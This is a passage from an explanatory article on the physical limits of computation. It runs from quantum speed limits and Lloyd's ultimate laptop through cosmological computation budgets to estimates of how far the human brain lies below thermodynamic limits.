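Most systems fall short of the maximum speed. Levitin and Tommaso Toffoli showed that essentially only the two-level state in the NOT gate reaches both the 1945 and 1998 limits. Noise makes the maximum harder to reach. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) reports that a system with some probability of being in every one of its possible states can never reach it. Margolus and Levitin also found that a system passing through a long sequence of distinguishable states, as in a long computation, can change state only half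 as fast as one that alternates between two. At that slower rate, adding one joule of energy to a computer allows at most 3 × 10^33 more operations per second.

### From one gate to one kilogram

A gate with energy E can flip a bit at most 2E/πħ times per second. Lloyd added this up over all the gates in a computer. The sum depends only on the total energy, so for one kilogram, with mc² = 9.0 × 10^16 joules, the most operations per second is

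2mc²/πħ = 5.4 × 10^50.

This is four times Bremermann's mc²/h before rounding. His argument was flawed, but its result was close because any limit that depends only on energy and Planck's constant must be a multiple of E/h.

Dividing the same energy among parallel gates does not raise the total number of operations per second. One gate with a joule of energy can flip 6 × 10^33 times per second. A thousand gates with a millijoule each can flip only a thousandth as often, so together they still perform 6 × 10^33 operations per second. Parallel gates help with tasks that split into independent parts, but a task whose steps depend on one another runs faster when the energy is concentrated in a few gates.

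The energy in the formula is the energy the machine has, which it need not use up. Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, points out that a machine can recycle energy from one gate to the next. A system can change state quickly without computing anything useful, so Woods also asked whether a general-purpose computer could get near the limit. He proved that if every gate leads to a distinguishable state, the gate rate can grow at most in proportion to power, and that a general-purpose machine can come very close to this. To do so, the system that triggers the gates must itself use quantum effects. Otherwise, speed grows only with the square root of power, so a hundred times the power gives ten times the speed.

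Lloyd's figure also assumes that all the mass is available as energy for computing, which means destroying the atoms. For a computer made of ordinary matter, he estimated about 10^25 atomic nuclei per kilogram, each storing one bit and flipping 10^15 times per second. That gives 10^40 operations per second, ten orders of magnitude below the first figure.

### The most memory in a litre

A computer whose highest possible entropy is S can store at most S/(k ln 2) bits.

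Lloyd estimated the highest entropy of a kilogram in a litre by treating all the energy as light bouncing around inside the volume V. Light at temperature T has energy and entropy

E = π²V(kT)⁴/(15ħ³c³) and S = 4E/3T.

Setting E to 9.0 × 10^16 joules and V to one litre gives a temperature of 590 million kelvins, and Lloyd compares the working machine to a thermonuclear explosion. The entropy is 2.0 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, which corresponds to 2.1 × 10^31 bits of memory. Including other kinds of particles would raise this figure only slightly, since even 10,000 times as many kinds would multiply the memory by ten.

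The Bekenstein bound is a more general limit that does not depend on what the machine is made of. A sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits.

This bound allows 1.6 × 10^42 bits for a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, about 75 billion times Lloyd's estimate. The two figures are compatible because the bound is only a maximum. Black holes reach it exactly, but the hot light in Lloyd's estimate holds far less information.

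The bound also gives a limit on communication that avoids Bremermann's mistake. Light takes 2R/c seconds to cross the sphere. Dividing the most information the sphere can hold by this time cancels the radius and leaves πE/(ħ ln 2) bits per second, or 3.9 × 10^51 for a kilogram. Deffner and Campbell credit Bekenstein with deriving essentially the same limit as Bremermann's from thermodynamics and the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

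### Why a fast computer must work in parallel

If the ultimate laptop uses all its memory, each bit flips about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second. Light travels about a hundredth of a nanometre between flips, roughly a tenth of the width of an atom. The machine is about ten centimetres across, so light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross it, and each bit flips about eight billion times in that interval.

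Distant parts of the laptop must therefore perform many operations before they can exchange results. If every step of a calculation needed a result from the opposite side, the laptop could perform only about three billion steps per second, similar to the clock rate of an ordinary laptop. The enormous total is thus useful to an agent mainly for thinking that splits into many separate pieces.

W. W. Bledsoe found a related limit as soon as Bremermann told him of the conjecture in 1960. Signals cross a smaller memory faster, but it holds fewer bits, and the smallest conceivable machine has two bits. Assuming Bremermann's rate and no material denser than 20 grams per cubic centimetre, Bledsoe calculated that no computer can fetch information from memory in less than about 10^-20 seconds. This limits the speed of machines that take one step at a time, but larger machines can fetch many bits at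 once.

Compressing a computer shortens the delay but reduces the memory. The total number of operations per second stays the same because the energy does. In Lloyd's formula, squeezing the laptop into a ten-thousandth of its volume cuts the memory to a tenth.

Compression has to stop when the computer becomes a black hole. A one-kilogram computer reaches this point at a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, far smaller than a proton. Lloyd calculated that the hole could store only 3.8 × 10^16 bits but would still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Flipping a bit would take about as long as sending a signal round the hole, so every part could use the others' latest results and the computation would be fully serial.

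Black holes lose energy as radiation, so a one-kilogram black hole computer would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, enough time for at most 10^32 operations. The user would then have to recover the answer from the radiation. Lloyd thought this possible only if black holes release the information that falls into them, in altered form, and he noted that a full account needs a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists do not have. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, calculate that only half of a black hole's energy would be available for computing. Margolus and Levitin's proof of the speed formula leaves out gravity, so applying the formula to black holes needs care. *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem* (2008) proposes a version for strong gravity and rejects an earlier version by Lloyd.

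### Removing errors and heat

Even a reversible machine releases heat when it corrects errors, and the ultimate laptop can get rid of the erased information only through its surface. Lloyd assumed that the laptop radiates at the temperature of its memory and that this radiation carries the errors away. He calculated that it would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, it would need 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun, and would radiate the energy equivalent of its whole mass within a nanosecond. Lloyd took this as a clear sign that a real computer would have to run more slowly than the limit.

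Errors may be harder to remove than this. In Reilly and Lloyd's calculation, errors that occur with small probability ε add roughly ε log₂(1/ε) bits of disorder per operation, because the machine must locate each error as well as reverse it. At one error per ten billion operations, that is over 30 bits per error. A machine that can shed only one bit per error would have to be tens of times more reliable. The machine also needs blank bits for its corrections, and the number grows with the length of the computation.

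A cooler computer made of intact atoms avoids the most extreme heat, but moving data in and out is still a problem. Lloyd estimated that reading and writing 10^23 bits one at a time, at 10^12 bits per second, would take thousands of years.

### Jordan's challenge

Lloyd's limit bounds how often a system can change to a distinguishable state, so it limits computing speed only if each operation requires such a change. Conventional digital computers meet this condition because flipping a bit always produces a distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that some quantum computers do not.

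Stephen Jordan's design adds a clock to the computer, made of a row of qubits that are all 0 except for a single 1. The position of the 1 records how many gates the computer has performed. When the 1 moves forward one place, the computer applies the next gate to the data, and when it moves back, the computer undoes that gate. Richard Feynman proposed this kind of clock in the 1980s.

Jordan spreads the 1 over a wide stretch of the row as a quantum wave that travels forwards. For a computation of G gates, he puts about G idle steps before the real gates and G after them. The wave starts among the first idle steps, passes over the gates and ends among the last idle steps, where the data register contains the finished answer.

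A wave this wide still overlaps heavily with its earlier position after moving one place. The machine therefore passes through only about three fully distinguishable states while it performs all G gates, however large G is. The timing of each gate is very uncertain, but the timings are correlated so that the gates still act in the right order. Jordan allowed for the wave spreading out as it moves. With 2G idle steps at each end, a single run succeeds at least 88% of the time.

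In this design, the average energy above the minimum falls as 1/G², while the number of gates per second falls only as 1/G. Gates per second per joule therefore grow in proportion to G, without limit. This disproves the claim that energy alone limits the speed of computation.

The machine does not get faster, however. If the forces between its qubits have a fixed strength, longer computations run more slowly, and they beat Lloyd's formula only because their energy falls even faster than their speed. A second version keeps a constant speed as G grows while its energy spread shrinks. It therefore exceeds a limit based on the spread, but its average energy is not close to the minimum. Jordan would have to strengthen the forces by a factor of G or G² to make the speed grow without limit at constant energy. He left open whether any design could avoid this.

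The construction also assumes an accurately built machine with no outside disturbance. Jordan did not know whether the construction could tolerate faults and noise, and he considered this the most basic open question about its realism. The simplest clock needs at least one extra qubit per gate, so a trillion-gate computation needs at least a trillion extra qubits. He described ways to shorten the clock, but they require more qubits to interact at once.

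In *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, Sinitsyn (2017) doubted that Jordan's comparison was fair, partly because correcting errors might use up the energy saved. He offered a simpler exception. A machine reads a long string of 0s and 1s, counts the 1s and divides the count by an even number 2n. It must then answer either 0 or n, without naming the remainder. For example, if 2n is 4 and the count is 8, the remainder is 0, so the machine must answer 2.

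A conventional computer updates its count by flipping bits. Sinitsyn's machine rotates a single qubit by 1/n of a half turn for each 1 in the string, which takes 1/n as long as a full flip at the same energy. The remainders 0 and n leave the qubit in opposite states, so one measurement at the end can always rule out one of them. The speedup is real, but the task is very narrow, because measuring the qubit cannot determine the remainder. Small errors in the rotations also build up, so longer strings require more precise control.

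Jordan himself thought it unlikely that the universe allows unlimited computing speed. He suggested that a limit could come from how densely qubits can be packed and how fast signals travel. A gate that acts on two neighbouring qubits needs at least the time a signal takes to pass between them, which is about

t = 1/(v × ρ^(1/3)),

where ρ is the number of qubits per unit of volume and v is the signal speed.

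With 2.1 × 10^31 bits in a litre, neighbouring bits are 3.6 × 10^-12 metres apart, and light covers this distance in 1.2 × 10^-20 seconds. If every bit takes part in one operation in that time, the total is about 2 × 10^51 operations per second, only a few times Lloyd's figure. This is good evidence that his ceiling is about right for a kilogram of hot light in a litre, even if energy does not limit computation directly. It is weaker evidence about matter in general, because packing the litre as densely as the Bekenstein bound allows would raise the total to about 10^66, although black holes are the only things known to reach the bound. Jordan also cautioned that combining such densities with the speed of light may not be valid, because distance may become hard to define where quantum gravity matters.

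Machines that compute by flipping bits therefore cannot exceed 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second per kilogram. The same figure is a well-supported estimate of the limit for all possible quantum machines, though that estimate relies on more than the theorem. The table gives the limits for one kilogram and, where size matters, one litre.

| Limit | Formula and value | What it restricts | How firmly established |
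|---|---|---|---|
| Bremermann's limit | mc²/h = 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second | Bits sent through a machine's internal channels | Conjecture based on a misreading of the uncertainty relation; the size of the figure is about right |
| Mandelstam-Tamm limit | t ≥ πħ/2ΔE | Time to reach a distinguishable state, given the energy spread | Proved from quantum mechanics |
| Margolus-Levitin theorem | t ≥ πħ/2E | Time to reach a distinguishable state, given the average energy | Proved from quantum mechanics |
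| Ultimate laptop's speed | 2E/πħ = 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second | Total rate of operations, serial or parallel | Follows from the theorem if every operation ends in a distinguishable state; some quantum designs avoid this condition |
| Ultimate laptop's memory | S/(k ln 2) = 2.1 × 10^31 bits | Information stored at the highest entropy | Estimate that treats the machine as hot light |
| Bekenstein bound | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) = 1.6 × 10^42 bits | Information in a sphere of radius R | Strong theoretical support; no direct experimental test |
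| Communication delay | 2R/c = 3 × 10^-10 seconds | How soon one side can use the other's results | As firm as the rule that no signal outruns light |
| Error removal | About one error in 10^10 operations | Error rate at full speed | Rough estimate that depends on how the machine sheds heat |
| Packing and signal speed | t ≥ about 1/(vρ^(1/3)) | Time for a gate between neighbouring qubits | Sound if qubits have a maximum density; nobody knows the ultimate value |

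## The most computation any agent could ever perform

The most steps an agent could ever perform is its maximum rate of erasure or operation multiplied by the time available. Estimates range from about 10^55 steps for a civilisation living on the Earth's sunlight to about 10^120 for an agent using everything a single observer could ever collect. These estimates rest on very different assumptions, and some count erasures while others count operations.

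### Sunlight and mass

Sunlight reaches the Earth at a rate of 1.7 × 10^17 watts. A civilisation that caught all of it and used it only to erase bits at 300 kelvins could erase at most 6 × 10^37 bits per second. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years, so the civilisation could erase at most about 10^55 bits in total.

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, enough for 1.3 × 10^47 bit erasures per second at 300 kelvins, or 2 × 10^64 over the same period. A shell that absorbed all this light and released the heat at that temperature would need a radius 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. A shell at 30 kelvins could erase ten times as many bits with the same light, but its radius would have to be a hundred times larger because colder surfaces radiate much less heat per unit area.

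These figures don't apply to a reversible machine, because it can reuse its energy. Bremermann calculated a total of this kind in 1962. People had told him that computers must have some limit because the universe contains a finite number of particles, and he wanted a number. He multiplied his rate of 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram by the mass of the Earth and by ten billion years, the upper end of his range for the Earth's age. The result is 4 × 10^92 bits, which he gave as about 10^93. This assumes that all of the Earth's mass is used as energy for computing. If the atoms stayed intact and performed 10^40 operations per second per kilogram, the total would be about 2 × 10^82 operations.

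### The universe so far

Problems that require processing more than 10^93 bits are sometimes called transcomputational. *transcomputational problems* (2015) points out that raising that exponent by less than 30 gives a number larger than the estimated computational capacity of the known universe. Lloyd made this estimate in *Computational capacity of the universe* by applying the speed limit for a single machine to all the matter whose light has had time to reach us.

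He ignored factors of a few throughout. If the universe has age t, light has travelled a distance of about ct, so the visible volume is about c³t³. With an average density of matter ρ, it contains energy ρc² × c³t³. Dividing by ħ gives the most operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total:

operations ≈ ρc^5t^4/ħ.

Lloyd took the density ρ to be about 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre. For a universe 13.8 billion years old, the volume is about 2 × 10^78 cubic metres and the energy is 2 × 10^68 joules. That energy allows 2 × 10^102 operations per second, for a total of 8 × 10^119 operations, or about 10^120.

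Multiplying today's rate by the whole age of the universe is reasonable because the energy of a given collection of matter stays nearly constant as space expands. But radiation, which dominated for about the first 700,000 years, loses energy with expansion, so its energy grows without limit as one goes back towards the beginning. Lloyd showed that the number of operations in that period was still finite, at most twice what a constant rate would give. Inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion that probably came before that period, adds only about 10^20 operations, give or take twelve orders of magnitude.

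The formula becomes simpler if the universe has the critical density, which is just low enough for it to expand forever. This density is about 1/Gt², where G is the strength of gravity, and the total becomes

operations ≈ (t/t_P)²,

where t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. The total grows with the square of the age because more matter comes into view as time passes. This version gives almost 10^122, so the estimate is only good to within an order of magnitude or two.

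To estimate the memory, Lloyd treated all the matter as radiation, as he had for the ultimate laptop. The number of bits is then roughly the number of operations raised to the power 3/4, or 10^90. Including gravity could raise this to 10^120. That figure relies on the holographic principle, under which a region's surface area limits the information it can hold. Lloyd cautioned that a proper calculation needs a quantum theory of gravity.

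No agent could have performed close to this many operations. The total counts operations since the beginning of the universe and includes those performed by matter in regions too far apart to have combined their results.

### What one observer can still collect

The accelerating expansion of space prevents the budget from growing forever with the square of the universe's age. With such growth, an agent could eventually perform any finite computation. Krauss and Starkman's *Universal Limits on Computation* assumes that the acceleration comes from a cosmological constant, a fixed amount of energy per unit volume of empty space. Distances between galaxies not bound together by gravity then grow exponentially at a constant rate H. Anything beyond the distance c/H, called the horizon, recedes faster than light, so an observer can never reach it or receive signals it sends from then on.

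They imagined collecting as much energy as possible with self-copying machines that fly out in every direction at nearly the speed of light, convert the matter they meet into radiation, and beam it home. The energy can return only from matter that now lies within half the distance to the horizon, a region with an eighth of the volume inside the horizon. The expansion of the universe also stretches the radiation on its way back, and they calculated that on average only an eighth of the energy survives. That leaves one 64th of the energy of the matter inside the horizon, or 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

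The horizon also sets a minimum temperature. Quantum theory predicts that it gives off faint radiation at

T = ħH/2πk,

which is about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvins. A machine can stay colder than this only by running a refrigerator. Erasing a bit at this temperature takes at least 2.6 × 10^-53 joules, so the harvested energy is enough for 1.35 × 10^120 erasures.

This is close to Lloyd's figure for the past because both formulas contain the square of a time. That time is the age of the universe in Lloyd's formula and 1/H in the other, and the two happen to be about equal today.

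Krauss and Starkman also considered leaving the energy where it is and having distant machines use it on the spot, sending home only their answers before cosmic expansion cut them off. A machine a quarter of the way to the horizon would have about 15 billion years to compute. This arrangement yields only about a sixth as much computation as bringing the energy home. They concluded that Moore's law could not continue for more than 600 years in any civilisation, since doubling every 18 months for that long multiplies computing power by about 10^120.

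Their main limit applies to erasures. A reversible machine that held all 3.5 × 10^67 joules could perform 2 × 10^101 operations per second, so it would pass 10^120 operations in about 200 billion years. It would still have to erase its errors. If it erased one bit for every ten billion operations, 10^120 erasures would be enough for 10^130 operations. The maximum number of operations therefore depends on both the energy supply and the error rate, and nobody knows how low that rate could be.

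### Dyson's scheme for endless thought

In 1979, before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a finite store of energy could support an infinite amount of thought. He assumed that a creature could be copied in a form that runs at half the temperature, thinks half as fast and has the same experiences. Each thought would then use half the energy, so the creature would need a quarter of the power. Under this assumption, the rate of thinking is proportional to the temperature T and the power to T². If T falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, the number of thoughts grows without limit while the total energy used stays finite.

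Below some temperature the creature would overheat, because the most power that a fixed number of electrons can radiate falls as T³, faster than the creature's heat production falls. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, thinking in short spells and continuing to radiate heat while it sleeps. If its temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall as t^-p, its rate of thinking falls as t^-2p and its power as t^-3p. The total number of thoughts is then infinite if p is at most 1/2, and the total energy is finite if p is more than 1/3.

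With Dyson's choice of p = 3/8, a society that started at 300 kelvins would cool to 9.5 kelvins by the time the universe was 10,000 times its present age. It would then be awake 3% of the time and still have about a third of its energy. A society as complex as present-day humanity would need about 6 × 10^30 joules for all eternity, as much as the Sun emits in a few hours.

Dyson's scheme requires surroundings that keep cooling towards absolute zero. Krauss and Starkman pointed out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that in a universe with a cosmological constant, the surroundings stop cooling when they reach the temperature of the cosmological horizon. Each thought then requires a fixed minimum energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson accepted that his scheme fails if the expansion of the universe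 keeps accelerating.

Krauss and Starkman argued that the scheme would fail in any expanding universe. The sleepers need an alarm clock, which uses energy and must eventually break down while nobody is awake to repair it. A finite machine also has a finite number of states, so eventually it can only repeat itself. In their view, reversible computing does not solve this, because a mind that keeps observing the world must erase old memories to make room for new ones. Dyson replied that the core of his argument still holds if the computers are analog, storing information in quantities that vary continuously. That may answer the objection about finite states, but it does not lower the temperature of the horizon.

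The case against Dyson is strongest if the acceleration comes from a cosmological constant. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* examines other possible causes and finds some in which the horizon's radiation cools fast enough for life to go on indefinitely. Even then, the expansion would carry away any material for new memory, so a finite system could not grow without limit.

### Waiting for a colder universe

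The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at about 3 kelvins, and it will take about 1.4 trillion years to cool to the temperature of the horizon, the minimum of 10^-30 kelvins. One joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. At that temperature, the energy in the Earth's mass could power more computation than the energy in the mass of the entire observable universe could today. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) proposes that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should gather resources now and sleep until the universe is cold. The paper suggests that this could be why we see no aliens.

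The actual gain would be smaller, because a working computer heats itself. Sandberg and colleagues calculated this heating for a civilisation spread across a supercluster of galaxies and powered by the energy of its ordinary matter. If the civilisation had to finish computing within 10^33 years, before its protons decayed, the heat would keep its computer at 7.6 × 10^-6 kelvins. Their figures for power, temperature and time imply about 10^90 erasures, although the paper gives 10^80.

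If matter lasts longer than that, the civilisation could run on 10^10 watts, about the output of a large power station, at 10^-8 kelvins for 6 × 10^44 years and erase 10^93 bits. The match with Bremermann's number is a coincidence. Near the minimum temperature it could reach 10^115 erasures, but it would have to wait about 10^17 years after each one for the heat to escape. A message would take 326 million years to cross the supercluster, so separate parts of the civilisation would have to do most of the thinking independently.

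Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that the civilisation has no reason to wait. They argued that erasure uses up negentropy, the gap between a system's entropy and the highest entropy it could have. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of memory at any time, whatever the temperature of the sky.

Take a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine running on the flow of heat between them can power a machine that erases bits and puts the disorder into the cold rock. This works until both rocks reach the same temperature, and the number of bits erased is

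(S_max − S)/(k ln 2),

where S is the rocks' combined entropy at the start and S_max is their entropy at the end. No heat has to go into the sky, so its temperature makes no difference. Today's universe is full of such contrasts. In the view of Bennett and colleagues, the waiting argument goes wrong by assuming a store of energy that can do work but cannot absorb disorder.

Waiting lets a civilisation compute more only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to a uniform temperature. The only temperature difference left is then between this matter and the cooling sky. A civilisation that uses this difference continuously can perform almost no more erasures after the first round, while one that waits can perform a number roughly proportional to 1/T, where T is the final temperature of the sky.

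The reply is convincing about timing, but it does not lower the totals. An agent can start thinking now and still benefit from the cold later, as long as it does not release disorder into the sky while the sky is warm. Bennett and colleagues are unsure whether this benefit would remain in a more realistic model, partly because heat passes into the sky's radiation more and more slowly as that radiation thins.

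### The budgets compared

Each budget in the table is an amount of energy multiplied by the number of steps each joule allows. Erasures use up the energy, while reversible operations only require the machine to hold it.

| Computer and duration | Energy (joules) | Steps per joule | Budget | Assumptions |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Sunlight on Earth, 5 billion years | 3 × 10^34 | 3.5 × 10^20 | 10^55 erasures | Irreversible steps at 300 kelvins; sunlight only, no further conversion of mass; expansion irrelevant |
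| Sun's whole output, 5 billion years | 6 × 10^43 | 3.5 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^64 erasures | The same, with a shell that catches all the light |
| Ultimate laptop, one year | 9 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^41 | 2 × 10^58 operations | Reversible steps without errors; full conversion of mass; expansion irrelevant |
| Earth-mass computer, 10 billion years | 5 × 10^41 | 7 × 10^50 | About 10^93 bits | Reversible steps without errors; full conversion of mass; expansion irrelevant |
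| Supercluster at 10^-8 kelvins, 6 × 10^44 years | 2 × 10^62 | 10^31 | 10^93 erasures | Irreversible steps; full conversion of ordinary matter; protons do not decay; expansion cools the sky |
| Supercluster near 10^-30 kelvins | 2 × 10^62 | 10^53 | 10^115 erasures | The same, with almost unlimited time |
| Observable universe so far | 2 × 10^68 | 4 × 10^51 | 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits, or 10^120 bits with gravity | Reversible steps without errors; full conversion of mass; ignores the barriers that expansion puts between regions |
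| Everything one observer can still collect | 3.5 × 10^67 | 4 × 10^52 | 1.35 × 10^120 erasures | Irreversible steps; full conversion of mass; acceleration from a cosmological constant |
| Dyson's society, forever | 6 × 10^30 | No limit | No limit | Irreversible steps; stored energy, no conversion of mass needed; expansion without a minimum temperature |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the amount of energy. The observable universe contains nearly 10^27 times as much energy as the mass of the Earth, which accounts for almost all of the difference between 10^93 and 10^120.

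The Earth-mass computer could perform about 10^28 times as many operations as one powered by the Sun's output, even though the Sun will emit about a hundred times more energy than the Earth's mass contains. The difference comes from how many operations each joule allows. At room temperature, a joule is enough for only 3.5 × 10^20 erasures, while a reversible machine can use the same joule for up to 6 × 10^33 operations every second.

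Cold surroundings can make up for this difference. At the temperature of the horizon, a joule is enough for 4 × 10^52 erasures, about ten times the number of operations a joule could have supported since the Big Bang.

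## How far brains and present chips lie below the limits

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. To measure how far it lies below the physical limits, we also need to estimate how much it computes, but neuroscientists know too little about how it processes information to do this directly.

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy estimated how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to perform any mental task that a person can, given the right software. After consulting more than 30 experts, he concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 are plausible. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%.

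### Estimating what would match a brain

Carlsmith relied most on a count of the brain's signals. Brain cells called neurons send each other electrical pulses, or spikes, through junctions called synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. A simple model needs one FLOP per signal, to add the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's total. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 to cover learning and other complications, which gives his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modelling when each of the brain's 10^11 neurons fires gives about the same range.

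The count could be too low. A model that updated every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. One research team trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron. Running one such network for every neuron in the brain would take about 10^21 FLOP/s.

It could also be far too high. Carlsmith tried the same kind of count on the V100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) used for AI. The chip has 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs 10^14 FLOP/s. Someone who counts a brain's parts without knowing how they work together could overestimate in the same way.

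Another method starts from a task that computers already do. According to Open Philanthropy, a program that labels photographs about as well as people do needs 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second. Scaling this to a whole brain requires guessing what share of the brain does comparable work and how much better human vision is than the program. Carlsmith's guesses, which he called "very made-up", gave 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A third method compares how fast brains and supercomputers move information, and assumes that both have the same ratio of computing to communication. One such estimate is 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

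All these figures are amounts of computing that would be enough, but a better design than the brain's might need much less. A computer would need memory as well as speed, and storing the strength of every synapse would take the memory of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s.

### The Landauer ceiling for 20 watts

At a body temperature of 310 kelvins, Landauer's minimum is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules per bit. A brain that spent all its power on erasing bits could therefore erase at most

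20 / (3.0 × 10^-21) = about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the ceiling on the brain's computation depends on the temperature of the skull and blood, because the brain sheds its heat through them. Cold air outside the head therefore does not raise the ceiling. Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, is very confident in the ceiling but expects the brain to compute far less. Most of what happens in brain cells is maintenance, which produces heat without computing anything.

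Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, considers the ceiling reasonable but extremely loose. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, he compares it to using the world's population as an upper limit on fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. Neurons waste energy by boosting their signals above the surrounding noise and by relying on molecules drifting across gaps. He also doubts that neurons do much hidden computation, because they are similar across species and it seems implausible that those of very simple animals do so much.

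David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute points out in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its output fibre, the axon. By Carlsmith's figures, one spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 kT of heat. Wolpert helped calculate that ribosomes, which assemble proteins, come within about two orders of magnitude of Landauer's minimum, but he expects neurons to be much less efficient. He accepts the ceiling as a first estimate but says a rigorous version would take a large research project, partly because the brain keeps taking in new information while it computes.

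Michael Frank, the reversible-computing expert, also told Open Philanthropy that the ceiling is reasonable. He sees no sign of anything like reversible computing in biology. But he does not rule out slow chemical processes that help the brain think while releasing less than kT per step. If they exist, he expects they would add little to the computing needed to simulate a brain.

A limit on erasures does not automatically limit FLOP, because a reversible process can do a lot of computing without erasing anything. But Riedel and Kaplan both think one FLOP is probably enough to reproduce whatever the brain does each time it erases a bit, which would make 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s a safe upper limit on the computing needed to match the brain.

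The brain's chemical fuel suggests a tighter upper limit on its computing speed. Each molecule of ATP, the brain's main energy carrier, releases about 25 kT when it breaks down, so a 20-watt brain can use at most 2 × 10^20 of them per second. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the work of one FLOP. That would limit the brain to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, still 20,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate.

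### Is the brain already near its limit?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows at its temperature. He notes that after each spike, the brain has to pump thousands of ions back across the membrane of every stretch of nerve fibre. Jacob Cannell quotes and rejects this argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. In an earlier essay, *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argued that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of its energy limit, given its size. If he is right, engineers who match the brain's efficiency will have little room to improve on it. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, disputes Cannell's argument step by step.

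The two sides count energy in electronvolts (eV). Landauer's minimum at room temperature is 0.018 eV, which both round to 0.02.

Cannell first considers reliability. Heat sometimes pushes a bit over the energy barrier between 0 and 1. He calculates that a barrier of 0.02 eV gives an error rate of 49%, barely better than chance, and that 0.1 eV gives 1%. The chance of crossing a barrier of energy E is roughly e^(−E/kT), which is about 10^-17 at 1 eV. Cannell therefore uses about 1 eV for a reliable bit, roughly 50 times Landauer's minimum.

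The reply is that the energy in the barrier does not have to turn into heat. A machine can recover most of it and lose only 0.02 eV when it erases the bit, however reliable the bit was. The experiment by Jun and colleagues supports this, because its erasures always succeeded and took only about 0.018 eV when done slowly.

Cannell answers, correctly, that ordinary computers do not recover this energy. Other estimates for ordinary transistors are close to his estimate. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, assume that the best possible ordinary transistors would lose between 0.2 and 6 eV each time they switch.

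Cannell's second step concerns synapses, which he thinks do something like multiplying two numbers. They do this in analogue form, with the size of a current representing a number. A current made of N charged particles fluctuates randomly by about √N particles, so telling 2^n levels apart takes around 2^(2n) particles, or about 65,000 for 8-bit precision. He rounds this up to 100,000 and uses it to estimate the energy per multiplication, which the reply gives as about 6,000 eV.

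DaemonicSigil objects that nothing in physics requires multiplication to be analogue. A digital machine that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them erases at most 16 bits, which takes 0.32 eV at 0.02 eV per bit.

That figure is for a machine that erases nothing while computing the answer. An ordinary 8-bit digital multiplier erases about 500 bits, so even at Landauer's minimum it would need 9 eV. If it has 3,000 transistors and each loses 1 eV, it needs 3,000 eV before counting the wires, which is half of Cannell's analogue figure. His number is therefore reasonable for conventional hardware, provided that synapses need 8 bits of precision. He cites measurements of around 5 bits, which would take only about 1,000 particles, but argues that learning requires more precision and that the most precise synapses use most of the energy.

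Wiring comes third. Cannell estimates that sending a bit along a wire uses 0.1 to 1 eV per nanometre, depending on how reliable the signal has to be, which adds up to 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's wiring. DaemonicSigil replies that moving a bit does not erase it, so the physical minimum is zero. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and the energy that set it moving can be recovered when it is stopped. Light and superconducting wires can also carry signals with very little loss, but Cannell considers both impractical for the short connections that dominate brains and chips, because light has too long a wavelength and superconductors need extreme cold.

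An ordinary chip wire loses energy in proportion to the square of its voltage. With the wire properties Ho and colleagues report, the loss is 1.2 eV per nanometre at 1 volt, close to Cannell's upper figure. At 0.1 volts it is 0.012 eV per nanometre, well below his lower figure. His estimate therefore describes wires at the voltages chips now use and is not a thermodynamic minimum, even for wires of this kind.

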